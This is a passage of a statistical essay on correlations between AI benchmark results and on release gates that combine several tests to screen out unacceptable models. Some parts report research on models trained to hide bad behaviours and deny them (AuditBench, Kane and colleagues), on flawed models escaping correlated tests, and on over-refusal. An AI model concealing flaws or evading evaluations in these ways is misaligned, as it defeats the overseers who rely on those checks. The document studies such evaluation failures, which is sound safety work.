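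To find the interval, we work out how many models could pass both tests at other pass marks. In the last example of the previous section, 60 models pass a harder version of the first test and 240 pass an easier version of the second. Under the normal model, about 57 should pass both. Without that assumption, we know only that any model that passes the harder first test also passed the original, and any model that fails the easier second test also failed the original. Only 50 models passed the original first test and failed the original second, so at most 50 of the 60 that pass the harder first test can fail the easier second. The number that pass both is therefore between 10 and 60.

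We can do this for every pair of pass marks. Let $C(u,v)$ be the share of all models that are in the bottom $u$ on the first test and also in the bottom $v$ on the second. This function is the copula. If we had only the two separate shares $u$ and $v$, then $C(u,v)$ could be anything from $\max(0,\,u+v-1)$ to $\min(u,v)$. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. The table adds one known point: a third of the models are in the bottom half on both tests, so $C(\tfrac12,\tfrac12) = \tfrac13$. Raising a cut-off can't bring in more models than there are between the old cut-off and the new one, and lowering it can't remove more than that. The largest and smallest copulas through the known point are therefore

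$$C_{\max}(u,v) = \min\{u,\; v,\; \tfrac13 + (u-\tfrac12)^+ + (v-\tfrac12)^+\},$$

$$C_{\min}(u,v) = \max\{0,\; u+v-1,\; \tfrac13 - (\tfrac12-u)^+ - (\tfrac12-v)^+\},$$

where $x^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

A formula due to Höffding gives the covariance of two scores in terms of their copula and their marginal distributions $F_1$ and $F_2$:

$$\text{Cov} = \iint \big[\,C(F_1(x),F_2(y)) - F_1(x)F_2(y)\,\big]\,dx\,dy.$$

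If the marginal distributions stay the same, so do the standard deviations, and a larger copula gives a larger covariance and therefore a larger correlation. So the highest possible correlation comes from $C_{\max}$ and the lowest from $C_{\min}$. Grønneberg and colleagues show that mixtures of the two reach every value in between.

In the running example, each of these copulas corresponds to a specific way of ranking the 300 models on the two tests. Rank 1 is the lowest score, and models ranked 151 to 300 pass. For the highest correlation, the bottom 100 models have the same ranks on both tests, and so do the top 100. The models ranked 101 to 150 on the first test swap places with those ranked 151 to 200 on the second test, and each group keeps its order.

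For the lowest correlation, the 50 worst models on each test are the 50 best on the other. Counting from the worst, the 100 models that fail both tests have ranks 51 to 150 on each, and the 100 that pass both have ranks 151 to 250. Within each of these two groups, the order on one test is the reverse of the order on the other.

We can now convert each rank to a score on a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For these scores, the correlation is 1 minus half the average squared difference between a model's two scores. In the arrangement with the highest correlation, only the middle third of the models have two different scores. Those two scores differ by about 0.42 standard deviations, and the squared difference averages 0.18 for these models. Averaged over all the models, it is 0.06, so the correlation is 1 − 0.06/2, or 0.97.

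The lowest correlation is easier to calculate by averaging the products of the two scores. The 100 models at the extremes contribute −0.817 to the average and the other 200 contribute 0.084, so the correlation is −0.73. If we assume only that each score is normally distributed, the correlation can therefore be anything from −0.73 to 0.97. If each score is instead uniform, meaning every value in its range is equally common, the range is −0.56 to 0.94.

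These intervals are wide even in the most favourable cases. Grønneberg and colleagues found the shortest intervals when both pass marks are at the median and the two tests agree on every model. Even then, if scores on each test are normally distributed, the correlation could be anything from 0.33 to 1. They consider pass marks well away from the median more typical. In their example, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 12% on both tests, the interval covers nearly everything from −1 to 1.

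### The rank correlation needs no assumed shape

A rank correlation depends only on the copula, so we can bound it without knowing or assuming anything about the marginal distributions. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, Spearman's correlation is 1 minus 6 times the average squared difference between a model's two ranks. $p_{10}$ is the share of models that pass only the first test, $p_{01}$ is the share that pass only the second, and $p_{00}$ is the share that fail both.

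In the arrangement with the highest correlation, the models that pass only the second test rank higher on that test by $p_{10}$, the models that pass only the first rank lower on the second by $p_{01}$, and all the others keep their rank. The highest possible rank correlation is therefore

$$1 - 6\,p_{10}\,p_{01}\,(p_{10}+p_{01}).$$

Turning the second ranking upside down swaps the cells where the verdicts agree with those where they differ, and reverses the sign of the correlation. So the lowest possible value is

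$$-1 + 6\,p_{11}\,p_{00}\,(p_{11}+p_{00}).$$

In the running example, these limits are 17/18, or 0.94, and −5/9, or −0.56. They are the same as the limits for uniform scores, because replacing scores with ranks makes both marginal distributions uniform. (One can also calculate a rank correlation from the verdicts themselves, but each test then has only two distinct ranks, and Ekström points out that the result is just phi.)

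The choice between Pearson and rank correlation can matter a lot. In the example with scores of 90, 51, 49 and 10, the Pearson correlation is 0.999, but the rank correlation is only 0.94 if tied models share their average rank. The difference can be much larger. Suppose two tests agree on all 300 models, with 150 passing both and 150 failing both. By the formula above, the rank correlation must be at least 0.5, but the Pearson correlation could be negative. For example, suppose the failing models all score 49 on both tests, while 75 of the passing models score 100 on the first and 51 on the second, and the other 75 score 51 and 100. Then the Pearson correlation is −0.26 and the rank correlation is 0.78.

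So an outsider who wants to avoid assumptions is better off bounding the rank correlation. Even then, showing that the correlation is positive requires the two tests to give the same verdict on more than 87% of the models, wherever the pass marks are. With 300 models and median pass marks, at least 132 of the 150 models that pass the first test would have to pass the second too. If exactly 132 do, the tetrachoric correlation is 0.93.

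These limits also assume that we know the four shares in the population exactly. If the 300 models are a random sample, the standard error is about 0.05 for the lower limit of −0.56 and about 0.01 for the upper limit of 0.94. Both errors are small compared with the interval's width of 1.5.

### How plausible the extremes are

A defender of the tetrachoric correlation can reply that nobody expects real scores to look like the extreme cases. The correlation reaches its lower limit only if the 50 best models on one test are the 50 worst on the other and, among the models that pass both tests, those that do better on one do worse on the other. It's hard to think why two coding benchmarks, for example, would be related this way.

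The upper limit is less strange. At that limit, the tests rank the models almost identically, and their results differ only for models close to the pass marks. Two similar tests with little measurement error might produce roughly this pattern. The true correlation in the running example could therefore quite easily be well above 0.5, while a strongly negative one would need an unusual explanation.

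Yule's own data give some support to this reply. Besides the ages of married couples, he tried two other data sets with known correlations. For air pressure at two weather stations, the correlation was 0.76 and the coefficient varied from 0.70 to 0.85. For the lengths of two ivy leaves from the same plant, the correlation was 0.56 and the coefficient was 0.55 for three of the cuts and 0.70 for the fourth. The largest error across all three data sets was 0.14, which would be too large for many purposes but is small compared with an interval from −0.73 to 0.97.

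I would not rely too heavily on those three cases, though. Each compares the same quantity in two closely related places, so the two marginal distributions are similar. The marginal distributions of two benchmarks can differ much more, for instance if most models have near-perfect scores on only one of them.

The interval also attaches no probabilities to the values inside it. Reporting a range of −0.73 to 0.97 means that the table and the assumed shapes can't rule out −0.7, not that −0.7 is as likely as 0.5. Most people know something more about how two tests are related, so it is useful to state each piece of that knowledge explicitly as an assumption and work out how much it narrows the range.

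### What assumptions about dependence would buy

Moss and Grønneberg (2023), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, extended the method to tests with more grades and found that the intervals stay wide even with ten grades on each test. They concluded that a researcher who wants a useful answer has to know something about the copula, and not just the marginal distributions. For the running example, different assumptions about the copula have very different effects on the rank correlation:

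| Assumption about the copula | Possible rank correlations |
|---|---|
| None | −0.56 to 0.94 |
| Symmetric between the two tests | −0.56 to 0.94 |
| Positive dependence at all pass marks | no lower than 0.02, up to 0.94 |
| Normal | 0.48 |

A copula is symmetric if swapping the two tests leaves it unchanged. Moss and Grønneberg found that assuming symmetry shortens their intervals only a little. In the running example it doesn't shorten the interval at all, because the two extreme rankings are already symmetric.

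Positive dependence means that, at every pair of pass marks, at least as many models pass both tests as would if the verdicts were unrelated. This rules out negative correlations but barely raises the lower limit above zero. The one-factor model from the previous section implies positive dependence when the loadings on both tests are positive. Positive dependence seems a fair assumption for two tests of general capability, but it is much riskier for safety tests, given the negative correlations that Desai and colleagues found among them.

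Assuming a normal copula leaves only one possible value. The marginal distributions then make little difference to the Pearson correlation, at least for well-behaved shapes. In an example from Moss and Grønneberg, a correlation of 0.7 between normal scores becomes 0.682 after transforming both scores to be uniform, and 0.686 after transforming them to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal.

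A weaker assumption also gives a precise answer for the running example. A joint distribution is elliptical if its contours of equal density are ellipses with the same centre and shape. The normal distribution is one case, and others have much heavier tails. Moss and Grønneberg mention this assumption as a way to shorten the intervals, but don't calculate by how much. When both pass marks are at the median, the region that a dot falls in depends only on its direction from the centre. Elliptical distributions with the same correlation differ only in how far from the centre the dots tend to be, so they all have the joint pass rate given in the previous section for the normal distribution, $\tfrac14 + \arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. The correlation in the running example therefore has to be 0.5.

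So the tetrachoric correlation of 0.5 doesn't require normal scores in this case, but it does require the dots to form an elliptical cloud. The dots in the X-shaped example don't form one, and neither would scores that pile up at 100%. When the pass marks are away from the median, the estimate also depends on how far the dots lie from the centre, so different elliptical distributions give different correlations.

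Without such an assumption, the range is of little use to someone who has to choose the number of tests in a release process. An interval from −0.73 to 0.97 includes both 0.3 and 0.5, and in Pollanen's calculation the numbers of tests for those two correlations differ by thousands.

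## Checking the release decision without estimating the correlation

An evaluator who only has to decide which models to release needs to know how often an unfit model passes the whole set of tests. Pollanen shows that this rate depends heavily on the correlation, and proposes measuring the rate directly instead of estimating the correlation.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if the measures always fail together, which makes nine of them redundant.

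Real evaluators can be far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether one followed from the other. Their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

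### Two classes of model and one shared factor

Pollanen considers a team that has trained many versions of a model and must decide which to release. Each version is either acceptable or unacceptable by some criterion, but tests detect this imperfectly. The team runs $k$ tests on each version and releases those that pass at least $r$ of them. This rule is the release gate, and a gate with $r = k$ is a pass-all gate.

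A test passes an unacceptable model with probability $p$, the miss rate, and fails an acceptable one with probability $\eta$, the false-alarm rate. To allow errors to be correlated across tests, Pollanen uses the one-factor model from the section on normal scores, with a loading of $\sqrt{\rho}$ on every test, so any two tests have a latent correlation of $\rho$. The latent scores are assumed to be jointly normal, as they are for the tetrachoric correlation, but separately for acceptable and unacceptable models. For an unacceptable model, the factor $\theta$ measures how hard its flaw is to detect with the tests.

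A model passes a test if its latent score exceeds a threshold $c$, which depends on whether the model is acceptable. The threshold is 0.52 for unacceptable models, given a miss rate of 0.3, and −1.64 for acceptable models, given a false-alarm rate of 0.05. This is equivalent to using the same threshold for all models, with acceptable models scoring 2.17 standard deviations higher on average.

For a model with a given $\theta$, the tests are independent, and the earlier formula for the chance of passing each one becomes

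$$g(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\rho}\,\theta - c}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

The number of passes then has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a biased coin. Averaging over the bell curve of $\theta$ gives the chance of clearing the gate:

$$G = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Pr\big(\text{Bin}(k,\,g(\theta)) \ge r\big)\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The team calculates this integral twice. With the threshold for unacceptable models, it gives the false-clearance rate $q$. With the threshold for acceptable models, it gives the sensitivity $s$, the share of good models that the gate keeps. If the pool has $\Omega$ unacceptable models for every acceptable one, the chance that a cleared model is acceptable is

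$$\text{precision} = \frac{s}{s + \Omega q}.$$

With 100 bad models for every good one, 99% precision requires $q/s$ to be at most 0.000101, so the gate can clear bad models at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it clears good ones.

### How many tests it takes

If the tests are independent, a bad model passes all $k$ with probability $0.3^k$ and a good one with probability $0.95^k$. At least eight tests are needed to bring the ratio of the first probability to the second below 0.000101. With eight tests, $0.95^8$, or 66%, of the good models pass the gate.

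With a correlation of 0.5, an average bad model has a 23% chance of passing each test, but one with $\theta = 2$ has a 90% chance of passing each and a 41% chance of passing all eight. About one bad model in 44 is at least that good at escaping the tests. Under independence, every bad model has a 0.007% chance of passing all eight.

In a pool of 1,000 bad models and 10 good ones, about 31 bad models and 8 good ones would then pass all eight tests, so precision would be about 20% instead of 99%. The team could add tests, but it would need a great many. Pollanen calculated the following figures for pass-all gates with these error rates and this pool.

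| Latent correlation within each class | Tests for 90% precision | Tests for 99% precision | Good models kept at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 5,182 | 10% |

These are model calculations, not measurements, and no evaluator is likely to have 5,182 tests with the same error rates and correlations.

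Adding tests restores precision, but a pass-all gate then rejects more good models. Even a good model eventually fails a test, so the share of good models kept tends to zero as the number of tests grows. If the tests are independent, a team can avoid this by tolerating a few failures. For example, a gate that requires 15 passes out of 20 reaches 99% precision and keeps nearly every good model. At a correlation of 0.3, requiring all 20 passes gives only 86% precision. With 80 tests at the same correlation, pass-all is the only gate that reaches 99%, and it keeps 28% of the good models.

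Pollanen proves that, if the correlation is the same in both classes, precision rises with every extra pass the gate requires. A team that cares only about precision will therefore always choose pass-all, however many good models it loses. Pollanen recommends the most lenient gate that meets the precision target, since this keeps the most good models. If no gate meets the target, the team should admit as much instead of falling back on pass-all. (Requirements that are each mandatory in their own right don't belong in such a count, and need a separate pass-all check.)

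### The cost of misjudging the correlation

Pollanen's worked example has 500 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from training), of which about 2%, or 10, are acceptable. The team has 12 tests with the same error rates as before, assumes a correlation of 0.2, and wants 99% precision.

| Gate | Correlation | Good models kept | Precision | Expected number of bad models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
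| 12 of 12 | 0.2 | 62% | 0.937 | 0.4 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.2 | 86% | 0.792 | 2.3 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.616 | 4.3 |

No gate with 12 tests reaches the target, so the team might settle for requiring models to pass all 12, with a precision of 0.937. But if the true correlation is 0.4, precision is only 0.616 and the team should expect to release ten times as many bad models. Getting the correlation wrong in this way lowers precision about twice as much as letting models fail one test. The error matters even more if the team wants to use enough tests to reach 99% precision, because it would need 22 at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4.

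Estimating the correlation precisely enough to prevent this would be hard. In the running example, the tetrachoric correlation of 0.5 had a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.65, even with 300 models and assuming normality. If that were the correlation to use in Pollanen's table, the lower end of the interval would require between 74 and 377 tests, and the upper end far more than 5,182.

### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

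Suppose a release gate requires a model to pass three tests. Each test passes half of the bad models, and each pair of tests passes a quarter, as would happen if the verdicts were independent. A quarter of the bad models might pass all three tests, with the rest passing exactly one, divided equally among the tests. Or a quarter might pass none, with the rest passing exactly two, divided equally among the pairs. Both cases produce the same three two-by-two tables, and every tetrachoric correlation is zero. But the gate clears a quarter of the bad models in the first case and none in the second.

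Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that this happens with any three or more verdicts, and measured how much it matters when language models answer questions. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A one-factor normal model with the average tetrachoric correlation, 0.78, predicted 2.1%. Using a separate correlation for each pair of models raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The one-factor prediction was right for pairs, as it should be, but became steadily worse for larger groups of models. (Putting phi in place of the tetrachoric correlation was much worse still, with a prediction of 0.16%.)

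Seventeen problems is not many, and Chen's 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures runs from 1.7 to 3.4. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, there was no question that all the models got wrong. These results are also about models failing on questions rather than tests failing to catch models, but the structure is the same, since a model that no test catches is like a problem that no model solves. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the same one-factor normal model for the errors of language models. Chen recommends counting how often everything fails at once and putting exact binomial bounds on that frequency.

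Pollanen's claim that enough tests can reach any precision short of 100% also depends on the normal model, in which every bad model has some chance of failing each test and so eventually fails one. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which a language model's answer must pass a series of checks, and allows for wrong answers that no check catches. If one in 1,000 of the bad models in Pollanen's pool would likewise pass every test, precision could never exceed 1/(1 + 100 × 0.001), or 91%, however many tests the team added. A two-by-two table for 1,000 bad models would include about one such model, and the team could not tell it from a bad model that passed by luck.

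Extra checks can even do harm in Han's model. In one example, half of the answers are correct, and a check accepts on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, but these chances vary from answer to answer. The share of correct answers among those that pass every check rises to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after 20. Few correct answers are almost certain to pass every check, so a long series removes them faster than it removes the most deceptive wrong ones. Han tested the theory only on simulated data, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

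### A certificate from labelled cases

To avoid all of these assumptions, Pollanen proposes running the whole gate on models that the team already knows to be acceptable or unacceptable. The team counts how many of each class clear it. The counts give estimates of $s$ and $q$, and exact binomial bounds, named after Clopper and Pearson (Egon, Karl's son), allow for chance. The upper bound $U$ on the false-clearance rate is the highest rate at which a count as low as the observed one would not be too improbable. The lower bound $L$ on the sensitivity works the same way in the other direction. Precision is then at least

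$$\frac{L}{L + \Omega U}.$$

In the running example, 100 of the 300 models pass both tests, but the table doesn't show how many of those 100 are acceptable. Suppose an investigation finds that 100 of the 300 models are acceptable, and that 90 of the 100 acceptable models and 10 of the 200 unacceptable ones passed both tests. The estimated sensitivity is then 90% and the estimated false-clearance rate is 5%. If the team accepts a 5% risk of error and splits it equally between the two bounds, $L$ is 82% and $U$ is 9.0%.

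For future models with the same mix of two bad models for each good one, precision is at least 82%, and the best estimate is 90%. If there are 100 bad models for each good one, the lower bound falls to 8% and the best estimate to 15%. The calculation doesn't use the latent correlation, so these results would be the same if it were 0.5, −0.7 or 0.97.

A team will often want to compare several gates and use the one that looks best. This is risky with ordinary bounds, because the best-looking gate may have done well by chance. The team can instead fix a shortlist of $J$ gates in advance and divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among all $2J$ bounds. The chance that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so all of them hold together with at least 95% confidence. The team can then choose any gate on the list, including the most lenient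 one whose guaranteed precision meets the target. Pollanen describes this as a simple case of the method in *Learn then Test* (2021), which chooses settings for a prediction algorithm in the same way.

The drawback is the amount of data. Suppose the shortlist has 20 gates, so each bound may be wrong with probability 0.05/40, or 0.00125. Suppose also that the team has already shown that its gate keeps at least 30% of good models, about as many as the 74-test gate does. With 100 bad models for each good one, 99% precision requires a false-clearance rate of at most 0.30 × 0.000101, or about 1 in 33,000. In the best case, none of the $N$ bad models in the sample clears the gate. If the true rate were $q$, this would happen with probability $(1-q)^N$. The sample has to be large enough to make that probability 0.00125 at the highest permissible $q$:

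$$N = \frac{\ln 0.00125}{\ln(1 - 0.0000303)} \approx 221{,}000.$$

For a gate that keeps only 9.7% of good models, like the one with 5,182 tests, the team would need about 682,000.

The certificate requires so many bad models mainly because the target is 99% and the pool has few good models. The shortlist matters less, since a team with a single gate in mind would still need about 122,000 bad models. If the pool were half good and the target were 90%, the same calculation would require only about 200.

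Even 221,000 may be too few, because that number is enough only if no bad model gets through. A gate that only just met the requirement would clear about seven bad models. To have an even chance of clearing none, the gate would need an actual false-clearance rate of about a tenth of the permitted rate.

### Where the labelled cases would come from

Collections of models with known flaws are tiny by comparison. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models in *AuditBench*, each trained to have one of 14 bad behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and to deny it. If a gate caught all 56, and they counted as independent cases, the upper bound on its false-clearance rate would be 6.4%. With 100 bad models for each good one, that bound would guarantee a precision of only 14%, even if the gate never rejected a good model.

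The 56 models are also not independent cases, because they all started from the same base model and each behaviour appears in four versions. Pollanen gives the same warning about checkpoints from a single training run.

It is also unclear whether these models represent the bad models a gate would face in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated investigator look for the hidden behaviours. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. A gate's false-clearance rate could depend just as heavily on how the bad models were produced, in which case a certificate based on one kind would not apply to another.

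The labels also have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one in 1,000 of the models labelled unacceptable is actually acceptable, and the gate clears 30% of acceptable models. These mistakes alone would add 0.0003 to the measured false-clearance rate, which is ten times the permitted maximum in the example above. Labelling an unacceptable model as acceptable is more dangerous, because the tests will probably also miss a flaw that nobody noticed during labelling. A false clearance would then count as a success in the certificate.

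That sort of mistake is easy to make. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models with a hidden bad behaviour and five without. They tried ten ways of provoking it, and the two groups showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates, so someone labelling the models from their answers could not have told them apart. Deliberately implanting a flaw doesn't guarantee that the label is right either. Before using the AuditBench collection, Kane and colleagues filtered out models that did not show their supposed behaviour clearly enough.

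Even with perfect labels, the guarantee covers only the tests, pass marks and mix of models the team fixed beforehand. If the team changes a pass mark, the new gate needs its own evidence. The team also can't keep checking the bound as data come in and stop when it looks good. The bound applies to a model drawn at random from the pool, so it doesn't cover the model the team later picks as the best of those that cleared the gate.

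I think the certificate is clearly the best option when good models are reasonably common and a few hundred reliable labels are available. When only one model in a hundred is good, certifying a 99% target isn't feasible, and a team has to rely on a statistical model like Pollanen's or promise less. The certificate also doesn't show why bad models get through. A team that fails to certify its gate may have too little data or a poor gate, and it may not be able to tell which from the bounds alone. If the gate is poor, the team will want to replace a test with one that makes different mistakes. To find one, it has to study how the tests' errors are related. That also requires labels, since Pollanen warns that a correlation across a mixed pool of good and bad models may mostly reflect differences in their overall quality.

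## Which population the correlation describes

Two researchers can analyse the same benchmark results correctly and still report different correlations, because a correlation depends on the cases it is computed over. The results form a grid with one row per model and one column per question. Checking whether two questions, or two whole tests, are correlated means comparing columns, with models as the cases. Checking whether two models make the same mistakes means comparing rows, with questions as the cases. A team designing a release gate also compares columns, but does so separately for acceptable and unacceptable models.

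Correlations across models and correlations across questions can differ a lot within one grid. Suppose half of the models answer each question correctly with probability 80%, the other half with probability 20%, and the answers are otherwise independent. Across models, any two questions have a phi coefficient of 0.36, because a model that gets one of them right is probably strong. Across questions, any two models have a phi of zero, because all the questions are equally hard. If instead all the models are equally good and half of the questions are easy, the two values swap. Evidence that models make the same mistakes therefore doesn't show that two benchmarks are redundant.

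### Pools of good and bad models

Suppose there are two equally large groups of models, one averaging 1 on both tests and the other averaging −1 on both. Within each group, each score has a variance of 1 and the two scores are uncorrelated. In the combined pool, the covariance is the average covariance within the groups, which is 0, plus the covariance of the group averages, which is 1. The variance of each score is 1 within the groups plus 1 between them, or 2. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.5, even though a model's first score doesn't help predict its second once we know its group.

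With both pass marks at 0, 36.7% of this pool would pass both tests, which gives a tetrachoric correlation of 0.67. This estimate is wrong even for the pooled correlation, because a mixture of two separate normal groups isn't jointly normal.

More generally, suppose a share $w$ of the models belongs to one group, the group averages differ by $D$ on each test, and the correlation inside both groups is $r$. With unit variances inside the groups, the pooled correlation is

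$$\rho_{\text{pool}} = \frac{r + w(1-w)D^2}{1 + w(1-w)D^2}.$$

The correlation across a pool depends heavily on its mix of acceptable and unacceptable models. In Pollanen's release model, acceptable models score 2.17 standard deviations higher than unacceptable ones. If the correlation within each class is zero, an evenly mixed pool has a correlation of 0.54, but a pool with 100 unacceptable models for each acceptable one has a correlation of only 0.04. A team that computes correlations across its own mostly unacceptable checkpoints may therefore get a value close to the correlation within the unacceptable class, while someone who uses a public leaderboard could get a value far from it.

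An outsider can't undo the mixing without labels. Suppose an investigator finds that 150 of the 300 models in the running example are acceptable. The table below shows four ways the labels could be distributed. For each class, it lists the number of models that pass both tests, only the first, only the second, and neither.

| How the labels fall | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Tetrachoric correlation in each class |
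|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the tests | 50, 25, 25, 50 | 50, 25, 25, 50 | 0.5 |
| Both tests detect quality, with nearly independent errors | 93, 25, 25, 7 | 7, 25, 25, 93 | 0.01 |
| Every acceptable model passes a test and every unacceptable one fails a test | 100, 25, 25, 0 | 0, 25, 25, 100 | −1 |
| Acceptable models do better on the first test, unacceptable ones on the second | 50, 50, 0, 50 | 50, 0, 50, 50 | 1 |

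In every row, the two classes add up to the same published table. Pollanen therefore concludes that an unlabelled leaderboard, even one with raw scores, does not identify the within-class correlation without further assumptions. It doesn't identify the tests' error rates or the ratio of bad models to good ones either. The number of tests a release gate needs is very different in the first two rows.

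Pollanen suggests a partial remedy for teams that have an independent criterion, such as an evaluation they kept out of the suite. They can split the models by that criterion and estimate the correlation within each part. They also need separate evidence that the criterion tracks real acceptability, because a poor criterion leaves both parts mixed and some of the inflation remains.

Mixing groups can also lower a correlation. If one group averages 1 on the first test and −1 on the second, while the other averages −1 and 1, the pooled correlation is −0.5 when the scores are uncorrelated within each group. It is −0.25 when the correlation within each group is 0.5.

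### Samples of only the best models

Studying a narrower range of models usually has the opposite effect. Suppose two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 across all models, but a researcher looks only at models that did well on the first test. We can write the second score as $\rho$ times the first plus an independent error. Selecting models by their first score changes neither the slope nor the size of the error. It only reduces the spread of the first score, to a fraction $u$ of its original standard deviation. The correlation among the selected models is then

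$$\rho' = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{\rho^2u^2 + 1 - \rho^2}}.$$

For the top half, $u$ is 0.60. For the top tenth, it is 0.41.

Selecting by the average of the two scores has a stronger effect. The sum and the difference of the scores are independent, with variances of 3 and 1. The correlation between the scores is the variance of the sum minus the variance of the difference, divided by the total of the two variances. Keeping only the top tenth by average reduces the variance of the sum from 3 to 0.51 and leaves the variance of the difference at 1, so the correlation falls from 0.5 to about −0.3.

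| Models in the sample | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top half on the first test | 0.33 |
| Top tenth on the first test | 0.23 |
| Above the median on both tests | 0.27 |
| Top half by average score | 0.04 |
| Top tenth by average score | −0.33 |

The last value is negative because a model can get into the top tenth with an excellent score on one test and a good one on the other. Anyone who takes the top twenty models from a leaderboard ranked by average score may run into this problem.

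Each of these values is correct for the models it describes, but it is a mistake to estimate the correlation in one population and use it in another. For example, a company choosing among its ten best checkpoints needs the correlation among models like those, and the value for all models since 2019 would mislead it.

### Evidence from published scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared published scores on 15 or 17 benchmarks (its write-up gives both numbers) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It correlated the ranks of the raw scores because scores bunch up as models approach the maximum. Epoch also reports separate medians for pairs of benchmarks from the same category and pairs from different categories. One is 0.68 and the other is 0.79, but Epoch contradicts itself about which is which.

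Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, a rank correlation has a standard error of 0.5 when the two rankings are unrelated, so individual values mean little. The median is more stable, but it depends on which models people chose to test. One benchmark in the collection covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while another covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch warns that benchmarks spanning many years tend to correlate more highly with each other, because almost any test would rank models released that far apart in the same order.

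Desai and colleagues avoided gaps in coverage by running the same 53 models on every benchmark themselves. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four that were sensitive to answer format, then computed rank correlations for the remaining 48. For their confidence intervals, they resampled whole families of models instead of single models, because models in the same family tend to have similar scores. They also repeated the analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024, and their main findings held in both groups.

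One of those findings is a strong negative correlation between refusal benchmarks, which reward models for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise them for declining harmless ones. A pool that mixes cautious and permissive models would produce this correlation even if the two scores were unrelated among equally cautious models. The correlation across the whole pool therefore doesn't show whether a developer can fix over-refusal without making a model more compliant with harmful requests.

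### Evidence from right and wrong answers

Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers, coded as right or wrong, for pairs of benchmarks with such data. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Consistent with the raw scores, separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label, by 0.032 for safety benchmarks with the same label, and by 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal.

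*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, goes further by letting every question depend on several abilities at once. Ai2 fitted it to question-level results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method found two main dimensions without using information about what each benchmark was for, and Ai2 interprets them as safety and general reasoning. It correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark.

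Most benchmarks correlated with the dimension their designers intended them to measure, but BBQ, a test of social stereotyping that usually counts as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning. Desai and colleagues similarly found, in a different pool of models, that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for building weapons or hacking, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning because models score higher on it when they don't know or don't reveal the answers. Ai2 notes that all its models came out by March 2025 and that other benchmarks might produce other dimensions.

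A single benchmark can also mix several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, by comparing the correlations between its questions with those in random data that had the same pass rates. More than one dimension was stronger than in the random data, so a single ability could not explain the correlations. In Ai2's analysis, HarmBench's questions about copyrighted text were much less closely related to safety than the rest. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* states that its results are relative to one pool of models and might not hold in another.

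A correlation matrix also depends on which benchmarks a researcher includes. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describe safety benchmarks as heavily correlated, while Desai and colleagues often found weak correlations even among benchmarks with the same safety label. The two studies used different sets of benchmarks and models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used eight benchmarks and 192 models.

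With few models, the correlations between single questions can be almost useless. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by experts in many fields. They had right-or-wrong answers from 29 models on 428 questions and wanted to know whether the exam's eight subject areas measure separate abilities. That makes 91,378 pairs of questions, each with a two-by-two table of only 29 models. Even in the best case, with half of the models answering each question correctly and a true correlation of 0.5, one tetrachoric estimate would have a standard error of about 0.24. On average only 17% of the answers were correct, which makes the estimates worse still. The matrix of tetrachoric correlations was not a valid correlation matrix, and Sharma and colleagues gave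 up on using it for factor analysis. (Takayama and Shimizu repaired such a matrix for their language models by moving to the nearest valid one, after excluding questions that every model answered the same way.)

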